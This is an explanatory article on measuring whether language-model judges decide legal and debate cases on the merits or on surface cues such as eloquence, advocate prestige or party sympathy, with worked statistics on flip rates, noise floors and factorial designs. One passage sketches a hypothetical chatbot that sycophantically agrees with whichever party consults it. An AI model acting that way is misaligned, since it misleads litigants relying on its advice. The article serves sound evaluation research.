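# Measuring whether language models judge arguments on the merits or on surface cues, in law and debate

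## What counts as the merits and what counts as a surface cue

People use large language models to grade answers, compare arguments and advise on legal disputes. Each of these jobs ends in a verdict, such as which essay is better or which party should win. To test what those verdicts depend on, researchers change one thing in a case (a fact, a legal rule, the name of a speaker, the order of the arguments) and see whether the verdict changes too. The result means little until they have decided which changes should make a difference.

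Some institutions already let a model propose the outcome of real disputes. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, describes one such system in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system handles construction disputes between two parties who argue on paper, without a hearing. The association trained it on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Both parties must opt in. They check the system's understanding of their submissions, and a human arbitrator then reviews the proposed outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award. Suttle's *Judge Dread?* (2026), an article for the Law Society of Ireland's gazette, quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the whole concept is "to let the AI lead", so how much the human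 contributes is open to question. A law firm's note, Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), adds that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, so outsiders had no decisions to examine at that point.

### One dispute, argued twice

A homeowner hires a builder to lay a terrace. Under clause 8 of their contract, the owner pays for extra work only if he has agreed to it in writing beforehand. The ground turns out to be soft, so the builder telephones the owner, who tells him to do what he has to. The builder lays a deeper foundation and bills a further £3,000. The owner refuses to pay, citing clause 8, and the builder sues.

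The builder's lawyer might write: "The owner told the builder by telephone to do the extra work. The builder relied on that and did the work. The owner cannot now use clause 8 to refuse payment." Another lawyer with the same instructions might write: "'Do what you have to,' said the owner, and the builder took him at his word. A man who calls the ferryman across the river cannot refuse the fare on the far bank because he did not call in writing. No more can this owner shelter behind clause 8."

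Both versions make the same legal points and contain the same facts. The second has a livelier style, which some readers may find tiresome. A good judge could find for either party, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about how far a spoken instruction overrides a clause of this kind. But a good judge should not find for the builder after reading the version with the ferryman and for the owner after reading the plain one.

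The merits of a dispute are the law, facts and reasoning that should decide it. Here they are clause 8, the telephone call, the builder's reliance on it, and whatever legal rule governs people who invite others to ignore a contract term. A surface cue is a feature of the speaker, wording or layout that should not change the verdict in the task. The ferryman and the name of the lawyer's firm are both surface cues.

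Researchers can use the dispute to test a judge model, the language model that decides a case, compares arguments or grades an answer. In an invariance test, they change only a surface cue, such as by replacing the plain submission with the eloquent one, and check whether the verdict stays the same, as it should. In a sensitivity test, they change the merits, so the verdict should change too. For example, if the file contains no telephone call and no other sign of consent, the owner should win. If researchers then add an email in which the owner approved the deeper foundation, at £3,000, before the work began, the builder should win because the email satisfies clause 8.

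The version with the telephone call is different because it is a hard case, meaning a legal question on which competent experts disagree, so there is no agreed right answer. To find real hard cases, Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, looked for appeal decisions in which at least one judge dissented. They assumed that appeal judges are competent and are trying to give the best answer. Dissent is a convenient but imperfect sign of difficulty, since a unanimous court may have found a case hard, and a lone dissenter may have been wrong.

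The user's stated view is a further cue when a party consults the model directly. Suppose the owner pastes the contract into a chatbot and says that clause 8 surely protects him, while the builder pastes in the same papers and says that the telephone call surely settles it. If the model agrees with each of them, the papers cannot explain the difference. Sycophancy is agreeing with the user's stated view because the user holds it. If the owner also uploads a missing page of the contract and the model changes its answer because of that page, it has responded to the merits, even though the new answer pleases him. The risk of sycophancy is easy to see in products for one side of a dispute, such as the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* describes as a single-party tool that gives a non-binding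 simulated decision on the user's own submissions.

### Open to argument, but not ruled by the better advocate

The law forbids a judge to ignore the lawyers and read only the contract, even though that might seem safest. The judge must follow the principle of *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side", for which Suttle and Lillis trace two justifications. In modern practice it is a matter of fairness, because each party has a right to put its case. In its classical origins it also expressed a belief that a decision-maker who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right. On either view a hearing is worthless if the judge has already decided, so the right to be heard requires a judge whom each side has some chance of persuading.

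The decision must nevertheless be the judge's own. Societies appoint judges because they expect them to decide well, and a judge who repeats whatever the more impressive lawyer said is not deciding. Suttle and Lillis take their standard from the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, who considers it a virtue in a judge to be willing to change position in light of other people's arguments. She places this willingness between "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness". A judge can fail in the first way by agreeing with whoever spoke last, or in the second by keeping the same position after hearing a decisive reply to it.

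Amaya's account has the form of Aristotle's doctrine of the mean, in which a virtue lies between two opposite vices. Baumtrog (2016), in *The Willingness to be Rationally Persuaded*, similarly places the virtue for reasoners in general between never sticking to a position and never giving it up. A mean of this kind does not specify a correct amount of persuadability. Suttle and Lillis measured how far judge models' verdicts depend on which advocate argued each side, but they also decline to name a correct amount. In their view, whether a given amount is excessive is a political question that depends partly on how a justice system should treat people who argue less ably.

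Good advocates write well, but they also find better points, so a judge's tendency to side with them does not by itself show a fault. A capable lawyer for the owner might notice that, under another clause of the contract, no telephone conversation can change its terms. A judge who then finds for the owner has responded to a reason. To find a fault, an experimenter has to separate the points an advocate raised from the way the advocate expressed them, which is simple in an invented example but much harder with real submissions.

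The result may be worrying even when the judge responds only to content. If the owner cannot afford the capable lawyer, nobody mentions the second clause, and he may lose a case that he should have won. Suttle raises this as a problem of access to justice, because a highly persuadable model gives a structural advantage to those with the resources to hire the best advocates, human or artificial. A judge could look for missed points without help, but deciding on a point that neither party raised denies both the chance to answer it, which weakens their right to be heard.

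### Why relevance depends on the task

Whether a feature of an argument counts as a surface cue depends on what the judge has to decide. Eloquence, for example, is part of what judges assess in a public-speaking contest, but it is a surface cue in court, where the judge has to settle the underlying question. Suttle and Lillis similarly distinguish a legal decision-maker, who adjudicates the substantive issue, from a debate judge, who assesses the competing arguments. Asking a model "who argued better?" is therefore a different task from asking "who should win?", and the same response may be right for the first and wrong for the second.

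The identity of the speaker can also be part of the merits or a surface cue, depending on the context. In a legal system with binding precedent, a lower court must follow a higher court's ruling on the same point of law, even if it finds the reasoning poor. No court would have to follow identical reasoning published by a law professor in a journal, because the ruling's weight comes from its source. If an experimenter takes the builder's case and changes the label on an earlier decision from a binding appeal court to a trial court elsewhere, the merits have changed and the verdict may properly change too. If the experimenter changes the name of the builder's law firm from an unknown one to a famous one, nothing relevant has changed, even though this edit also swaps one name for another.

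Expert testimony lies between these two. Suppose that the parties dispute whether the ground really was too soft for the original foundation, and an engineer reports that it was. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, give the case for letting the engineer's reliability count. They start from Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. For a claim h and evidence e, with ¬h meaning that the claim is false, it can take this form:

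P(h|e) / P(¬h|e) = [P(h) / P(¬h)] × [P(e|h) / P(e|¬h)]

The left side gives the odds on the claim after the evidence, and the first bracket on the right gives the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged, and a higher ratio raises them.

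Hahn and colleagues then replace the evidence with a report of the evidence, ERep, from a source who may or may not be reliable (Rel or ¬Rel). The probability of receiving the report if the claim is true becomes:

P(ERep|h) = P(ERep|h, Rel) × P(Rel) + P(ERep|h, ¬Rel) × P(¬Rel)

Replacing h with ¬h in the same sum gives the other half of the likelihood ratio. The ratio thus combines content and source in a single measure of evidential strength. Because the formula multiplies them, each limits how much the other can affect the ratio.

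For example, suppose the judge initially gives soft ground a probability of 0.5. A reliable engineer would report soft ground with probability 0.9 if it was soft and 0.1 if it was firm, while an unreliable one would report it with probability 0.5 in either case. If the judge is certain that the engineer is reliable, a report of soft ground raises the judge's belief in it to 0.9. If the judge puts the probability that the engineer is reliable at 0.6, the report raises that belief only to 0.74. If the tests were perfect, so that a reliable engineer never erred, the report would make the fully trusting judge certain of soft ground but would raise the doubtful judge's belief only to 0.8. Hahn and colleagues describe the same limit on how far a partly reliable source can move a rational listener, however strong the message.

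They also checked whether people reason in this way. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues in which one speaker made a claim and another asked how he knew. In one dialogue, the speaker claimed that a drug was safe. He had read about either one experiment or fifty without side effects, in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener ought to be, from 0 to 10. Better evidence and a better source both raised the ratings, and the source had the larger effect. The combination of strong evidence and a reliable source produced especially high ratings, as the formula predicts. The students could not look at the drug experiments themselves and had only the speaker's word about what he had read and where.

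That limit supplies the reply to the Bayesian argument. The source's reliability matters because it tells the listener whether the evidence is as reported. Let E stand for the evidence itself, and suppose that the source affects only the report of it. A judge who can inspect E directly gains nothing more from knowing who reported it:

P(h | E, ERep, Rel) = P(h | E)

If the engineer attaches the soil measurements, the calculation and the published standard, a judge who can follow them doesn't need to rely on the engineer's reputation. Hahn and colleagues themselves accept that in some contexts an argument should "stand on its own".

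The reply is sound, but its strength depends on how much the judge can check. The judge still has to trust that the engineer took the samples at the reported locations, and some expert judgement rests on experience that nobody can write out in full. A judge checking a calculation can also make mistakes, so the author's record is still some evidence about who made the error. The reply is much stronger for the builder's lawyer, because the contract is in the file, the parties agree about the telephone call, and the judge can look up the law. A lawyer's standing might still help a busy judge guess whether a case citation is genuine, and Suttle mentions a database of 1,598 cases in which judges criticised AI-drafted submissions with invented sources. But the remedy for that problem is to look up the citation.

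Courts have a second reason to disregard prestige, which would hold even if famous lawyers were right more often than obscure ones. One element of a fair hearing, according to an administrative-law textbook that Suttle and Lillis quote, is that the decision rests only on material available to the parties, which they can therefore answer. The owner can answer an argument about the telephone call, but not the reputation of the other side's firm.

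A label such as "written by a leading expert" is a surface cue when the judge has the whole argument and the means to check it. When the judge has to take part of the argument on trust, the label may be evidence, and a model that gives it some weight is not necessarily making an error.

### An experiment from 1981

Psychologists varied the argument and the speaker separately before language models existed. Chaiken (1980) gave people a message with either two or six arguments, from a likable or an unlikable communicator. People with a strong stake in the issue responded to the number of arguments and not to likability, while those with little stake did the reverse. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, objected that the number of arguments may itself work as a cue, because a person can notice that a message has many arguments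 without thinking about any of them.

In their own experiment, Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments fixed at eight. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was considering policy changes and wanted recorded statements rated for broadcast quality. Each student heard one tape, in which the same man argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive examination to graduate. They varied the strength of the arguments, their stated source and the date of the change. The strong version used statistics and data, for example that such examinations had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an examination and now had a prestigious academic post. Students were told that the tape drew on a report by either a Carnegie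 commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. They were also told that the change would come either the following year, when it would affect them, or in ten years, when it would not.

The table gives the average attitude towards the examination in each group, in standardised units. Students who heard no message scored −0.18.

| Timing and arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
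|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the examination would affect the students, the quality of the arguments changed their attitudes by about 1.1 units on average, and the source changed them by about 0.1. When it would not affect them, argument quality changed their attitudes by about 0.3 and the source by about 0.7. Only the larger effect in each pair was statistically significant. Petty and colleagues concluded that people rely on the arguments when an issue matters to them (the "central route") and on cues such as expertise when it does not (the "peripheral route").

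The design contains both of the tests described above. Moving across a row changes only the source, and moving down from strong to weak changes only the arguments. Running both tests let the experimenters distinguish a student who had weighed the arguments from one who had relied on the name on the report.

The study is an uncertain guide to legal merits. Petty and colleagues classed arguments as strong if people in a pretest had mostly favourable thoughts about them, and weak if people mostly thought of objections. Strength therefore meant how a similar audience reacted, whereas the merits of a lawsuit are supposed to hold whether or not an audience likes them. The students also did not fully separate the quality of the arguments from the expertise of the source. When asked how qualified the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 11, students who heard strong arguments gave 7.6 and those who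 heard weak ones gave 4.9, a wider gap than the source label itself produced (6.8 against 5.7). The source was arguably relevant too, since on the Bayesian account a student with no time to study examinations policy has some reason to trust a Carnegie commission over a high-school class. Finally, the result depended on whether students had a personal stake in the examination, which has no clear counterpart in a language model.

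### Why a model has to take both tests

A model that answers "defendant" in every case would pass every invariance test. In the builder's suit against the owner, it would find for the owner whether the submission was plain or eloquent, whether the firm was famous or unknown, and whichever side it read first. But it would also find for the owner after the email of consent was added to the file, when any competent judge would find for the builder, and only a sensitivity test would detect that failure.

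The opposite failure is a model whose verdict changes whenever anything changes. Its verdict changes with the email, so it passes the sensitivity test, but it also changes with the ferryman. Write v(m, c) for the verdict on merits m with surface cue c. A satisfactory judge model gives v(m, c) = v(m, c′) when only the cue differs, and gives different verdicts for m and m′ when the law requires different outcomes. Not every change in the merits requires a different outcome. If the builder already has the owner's written consent, a second email confirming it should not change the verdict.

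The tests also differ in what the experimenter has to know beforehand. For an invariance test, the experimenter only has to be confident that the edit left the merits unchanged, and doesn't need to know who should win. For a sensitivity test, somebody has to know what the new verdict should be, or at least which way it should move. That is easy with the email but harder in hard cases, where experts by definition disagree about the answer. The experimenter could add a second telephone call to the builder's file, in which the owner repeats his instruction, and check that the builder does not become less likely to win, but nobody can say with any authority how much more likely he should become.

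## How changed verdicts become a measured effect

Suppose a researcher collects 100 disputes like the builder's, each with one written argument for the claimant and one for the defendant. A judge model reads both arguments and names a winner. In the first round, the claimant's argument carries the label "written by a leading barrister" and the defendant's carries "written by a law student". In the second round, the researcher swaps the labels and changes nothing else. The claimant wins 57 disputes in the first round and 43 in the second.

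These totals don't show what happened in each dispute. The model chose the same party both times in 70 disputes, whichever party had the barrister label in 22, and whichever party had the student label in the other 8.

### Flip rate and net shift

Let N be the number of disputes, t the number of verdicts that moved towards the favoured label, and a the number that moved away from it.

Flip rate = (t + a) / N = (22 + 8) / 100 = 30%

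Net shift = (t − a) / N = (22 − 8) / 100 = 14 percentage points

The flip rate is the share of disputes whose winner changed when the labels did. The net shift is the overall advantage that went with the barrister label, which is the gap between 57 and 43. If 15 of the 100 verdicts had moved each way, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the net shift would be zero because barristers' clients as a group would have gained nothing from the label. The net shift is therefore the relevant measure for favouritism, and the flip rate is the relevant measure for whether a particular litigant gets a stable answer.

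Real data can be almost this balanced. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares a Mistral model with Llama 3 8B on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Exactly one of the two models was right on 241 questions, but their total scores differed by only one question.

Papers do not always make clear which quantity they report. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) defines a "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that change, but describes it in a table caption as a difference in selection rates. Studies also need a rule for ties. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) counts a move from a win to a tie as a full flip but scores a tie as half a win, so the same move would add only half as much to a net shift.

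### Could the imbalance be chance?

The exact McNemar test uses only the 30 verdicts that changed. If the label favoured nobody, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that 30 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 8, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(30,22) + C(30,23) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016

Here C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 30. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. With 15 flips each way, p is 1.

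The test is "paired" because it compares each dispute with itself. An analyst who treated the two rounds as separate samples, with 57 wins in one and 43 in the other, would get a p-value only just below 0.05. Pairing helps because it removes the variation between disputes, some of which favour the claimant under any label. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends paired analysis wherever practicable.

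A small p-value can come with a small effect. In *FutureBench* (2026), a change of instructions made DeepSeek-V3 adopt a false answer on 22 items where it had not done so before, and stop doing so on 5. The p-value was 0.002, but the net shift was only 1.9 points across 902 items. In a very small sample, even a perfectly consistent effect can fail to reach significance. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports comparisons on eight or fewer recordings in which all five disagreements went the same way, which gives p = 0.0625, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

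A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects compatible with the data. For yes-or-no data on 15 to 100 items, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which here runs from about 3 to 24 points. Arawjo's simulations also support using mid-p, a variant of McNemar's test that counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives a p-value of 0.011 here. They do not support bootstrap intervals, built by repeatedly resampling the data at random, because these were usually too narrow below 100 items.

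Testing many labels on many models also produces false alarms. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran 18 McNemar tests on Qwen3 and MiniMax judge models and applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows. Only two differences remained significant. In a study with 30 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.0017 to count as significant, and the 0.016 in the worked example would not.

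### The noise floor

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 questions drawn from real cases, each with two parties and competing arguments. All three models sometimes named a different winner when given the same question again. The noise floor is how often the verdict flips between runs of an identical prompt. Without measuring it, a researcher cannot tell how many flips the label caused.

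A little algebra shows how to make the comparison. Suppose that in one dispute the model finds for the claimant with probability p under one labelling and q under the other. Two runs with different labellings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the same labelling disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the average from the first expression leaves:

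Flip rate − noise floor = (p − q)²

Across many disputes, the excess is the average of these squares. It is zero only if the label never affects the probability of winning.

The same 30% flip rate can therefore have different explanations. If the noise floor is 2%, the label accounts for most of the flips, and it probably helped the student in a few disputes, since 8 verdicts moved that way. If the noise floor is 28%, the excess is only 2 points. A barrister label that raised a party's chance of winning by 14 points in every dispute would produce that excess, because the excess is the square of the change in probability, and 0.14² is about 0.02. Such an effect barely changes the flip rate but appears in full in the net shift, because random flips go both ways and tend to cancel.

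To estimate the floor, the researcher runs each version several times and counts how many pairs of runs disagree. Ayyagari advises at least five runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines "flip rate" differently, as the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict. If eight of ten runs favour the claimant, that share is 20%, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, which is 36%. The 36% is the fair baseline for a label swap, because a swap also compares one run with another.

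### What temperature zero does and does not fix

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each word or part of a word from a list of candidates with probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely token, so in principle every run should be identical.

In practice, setting the temperature to 0 removes only some of the noise. When Yagubyan lowered it from 1 to 0, the share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The main experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of this instability may be position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or last.

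Ayyagari kept the order fixed and ran each comparison ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, two runs disagreed 4.94% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's verdict changed at least once in 12.5% of comparisons, and within those, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. If these comparisons are mostly close calls, as Ayyagari suggests, a set of hard cases will have a higher rate of disagreement between runs than a general benchmark, so researchers cannot reuse a rate measured in another study.

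The remaining noise comes from how companies run their models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, examines why the same request can get different answers even at temperature zero. In a passage that the software developer Willison quotes, it attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which alter how many requests the server processes together. That can change the rounding in the arithmetic, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

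A model that gives identical output on repeated runs may still change its verdict after an irrelevant edit. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the baseline runs reproduced their text exactly, so the noise floor was zero. Yet moving an irrelevant date in the prompt by one day changed whether the answer was correct on a median of 4.3% of items. If a label swap flips 5% of verdicts in such a system, the cause may be that the text changed at all, rather than a bias towards barristers. The remedy is a second baseline with a trivial edit, such as swapping two meaningless reference numbers. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a control of this kind, running each item ten times unchanged and ten times with a random string inserted, and reports that 2 to 9% of verdicts from leading models differ.

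At temperature zero, the verdict also doesn't show how close the decision was. If the model gives its verdict in a single token, a label that lowers the claimant's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the verdict every time, while a label that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 never does. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and gives an example in which rounding each probability to 0 or 1 triples the variance between questions. Researchers can instead average several runs at the normal temperature or, where the model answers without reasoning first, read off the probability of each verdict. A researcher who wants to know how a product behaves at temperature zero should still test it at zero.

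### Thousands of trials from a few cases

Because good legal cases are scarce and models are easy to rerun, a researcher might take 10 disputes, reword each in 10 ways and run every version 10 times. The resulting 1,000 comparisons are not independent. If the barrister label matters in one dispute because the law is finely balanced, it will probably matter in most of the 100 comparisons built on that dispute. Repeated runs add especially little information. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by the same Qwen3 judge, and for the smallest model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

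Miller gives a formula for the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate would vary from sample to sample, that allows for such groups. Score each comparison d as +1 if the verdict moved towards the favoured label, −1 if it moved away and 0 if it stayed. The average, d̄, is the net shift. For n comparisons i grouped into cases c:

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ci − d̄) )² ]

The formula adds up the deviations within each case, then squares the sum. Deviations that all have the same sign accumulate and increase the standard error, while unrelated deviations mostly cancel, so the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

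With m comparisons per case and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose 1,000 comparisons, 100 from each of ten cases, again give a 30% flip rate and a 14-point net shift. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11 to 17 points. If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 20.8 times larger, equivalent to having only about 48 independent comparisons, and the interval widens to about −1 to 29 points. Even this interval is too narrow, because the standard formulas assume many more than ten cases.

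In Miller's data from Anthropic models, grouping made the standard error 1.10 times as large on one reading test and 3.05 times as large on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for grouping by resampling whole questions, together with all their paraphrases. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that a single statistical model with a term for each question or group can compare any number of language models. With two language models, it gives the same results as Miller's formulas.

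More runs on the same ten disputes can show precisely how a judge model treats those ten, but a court or litigant would want to know how it treats disputes in general, which only more disputes can show. A researcher could reply that only the ten are of interest. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), official guidance written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows for this. NIST's summary, *New Report*, separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

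The wording of the instructions and the choice of model add uncertainty that none of these intervals include. Yagubyan found that two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority winners in 5 of 20 comparisons. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications, partly because analysts ignored choices like these. Collecting more data with the same prompt makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around a result that another prompt might not reproduce.

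### Sensitivity beside invariance

The two formulas also work for a change in the merits. Suppose that in each of 100 disputes the claimant should lose on the original file but win once the researcher adds a decisive document, such as the email approving the builder's extra work. The table shows how four imaginary judges would score. Net shift is counted towards the barrister label when the labels change, and towards the claimant when the document is added.

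| Imaginary judge | Same prompt, flip rate | Labels swapped, flip rate | Labels swapped, net shift | Document added, flip rate | Document added, net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: follows the law and facts | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Stubborn: always finds for the defendant | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Random: tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Cue-driven: finds for the barrister's client | 0% | 100% | 100 | 0% | 0 |

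The random judge shows no net shift towards the barrister, but a researcher who only counted changed verdicts would conclude that it had responded to half of the new documents. Its noise floor reveals the mistake, because its verdicts change just as often when the documents stay the same.

Real judge models will fall between these types, so a report has to give effect sizes with confidence intervals. The intervals matter most for a claim of invariance, because a non-significant test doesn't show that an effect is absent. With 15 flips each way, the 95% interval for the net shift extends about 11 points on either side of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets, before the experiment begins, the largest difference it will treat as negligible. It also tests the method on two samples from the same model, where it should find no difference, and on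 known differences, which it should detect. If a researcher set the limit at 3 points and the flip rate stayed at 30%, narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side would take about 1,300 independent disputes.

The invariance and sensitivity tests should also use the same disputes, at several levels of difficulty. A judge model that relies on labels only when a dispute is close will pass both tests if they include only one-sided disputes.

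## Varying the law and the sympathy of the parties in the same case

A factorial experiment combines a sensitivity test and an invariance test on the same dispute. The researcher writes a version of the case for every combination of the factors' settings, so two factors with two settings each give four versions (a 2 × 2 design). In the best-known legal example, an appeal, precedent supports either affirming or reversing the trial court's decision, the defendant is either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the rest of the file stays the same.

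### Two effects from four numbers

Suppose 40 judges each hear one of four versions of an appeal against a conviction, ten judges to a version. The table gives invented figures for the share who uphold the conviction.

| | Precedent supports the conviction | Precedent supports reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic defendant | 90% | 50% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 70% | 10% |

The main effect of a factor is the difference it makes on average across the settings of the other factor:

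Precedent effect = (90 + 70)/2 − (50 + 10)/2 = 50 points

Sympathy effect = (90 + 50)/2 − (70 + 10)/2 = 30 points

Precedent belongs to the merits, so the precedent effect is the sensitivity test. The sympathy effect is the invariance test, and it should be zero if the appeal turns on a point of law. (At sentencing, a judge may properly ask whether the defendant shows remorse, so some of the same details could be part of the merits there.)

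An average can conceal a difference between the columns. The interaction measures it:

Interaction = (50 − 10) − (90 − 70) = 20 points

Making the defendant sympathetic lowers the chance of an upheld conviction by 20 percentage points when precedent supports the conviction and by 40 when it supports reversal. If sympathy had helped the defendant by 20 points under one precedent and hurt him by 20 under the other, its main effect would have been zero.

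The design makes efficient use of a small sample, because all 40 judges contribute to both main effects. But each judge decides only one version, so the experiment can measure the net shift in decisions but not the flip rate, which is the share of judges who would decide differently if the version changed. For example, it can't show whether a judge who upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction would also have upheld the sympathetic defendant's. A language model can decide all four versions repeatedly, so researchers can measure its flip rate.

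### Federal judges and law students

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real war crimes appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They wrote fictitious briefs that focused on one easily understandable issue of law, and independently varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors asked to predict the result expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's characteristics.

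The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision "differed by 45 percent" between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

Spamann and Klöhn's sample was small, with 32 judges, or about 16 for each defendant. If the 45 means percentage points, the gap is about seven judges in sixteen, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 points either way. The sympathy effect could therefore be much smaller than 45 points, and the study could have missed a substantial effect of precedent. The precedent was also weak by design, and a summary reproduced in Bownds's *Decision-making* (2017) limits the finding to precedent "when weak".

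*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 91 students at elite US law schools with 31 judges (one fewer than in the original count). Unlike the judges, the students followed the law in their decisions and not how sympathetic the defendant was. The two groups also went through the documents differently and gave different written reasons. Statistical tests strongly rejected the hypothesis that students and judges behave alike, which is firmer evidence of a difference than a significant effect in only one group.

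### GPT-4o on the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal under conditions nearly identical to those of the human experiment. As with the students in that experiment, precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that the language model Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited, describes some of the prompts. One asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran reported "little success" with such prompts in the January 2025 version of the paper and changed this to "no success" in the revision.

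A handful of failed prompts on one appeal cannot establish the blog post's conclusion that the formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture, and later evidence counts against it. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments, comprising about 50,000 decisions on short written cases, and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. When asked to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what judges would do, the models became somewhat less formalist but remained far more rigid than people. When told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. The formalism therefore depends at least partly on the instructions, and a finding like Posner and Saran's describes how a model behaves under a particular prompt.

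Katz and Zamir also found that supplying precedents had little effect on the models. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's strong response to precedent in the war crimes appeal, unless the effect depends on the kind of precedent or the question it bears on.

A model that appears to follow precedent might be comparing the facts of the earlier case with those of the present one, as a lawyer would, or it might be copying the earlier outcome. Two settings of one precedent cannot distinguish these. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment on approval decisions that could. Each of 65 target cases comes with past cases that were either chosen for it or borrowed from a different target. The facts of the past cases favour approval or denial, and the cases are labelled APPROVE, labelled DENY or left unlabelled, which gives twelve combinations. There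 are also two controls, one with no search for past cases and one with a search that finds nothing. A model that reasons by analogy should respond more to the facts of past cases chosen for the target than to those of borrowed ones, while a model that copies outcomes should follow the labels. The approval rate was 53.6% with the empty search and 55.6% with no search, a difference well within chance, so searching alone had no detectable effect that could be mistaken for an effect of precedent.

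### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

A later experiment on judges also varied the kind of law. Lawyers distinguish a rule, which attaches a fixed result to a stated fact, from a standard, which requires the judge to weigh the circumstances. In the builder's dispute, clause 8 is a rule, while a clause making the owner pay for extras "where fair and reasonable" would be a standard.

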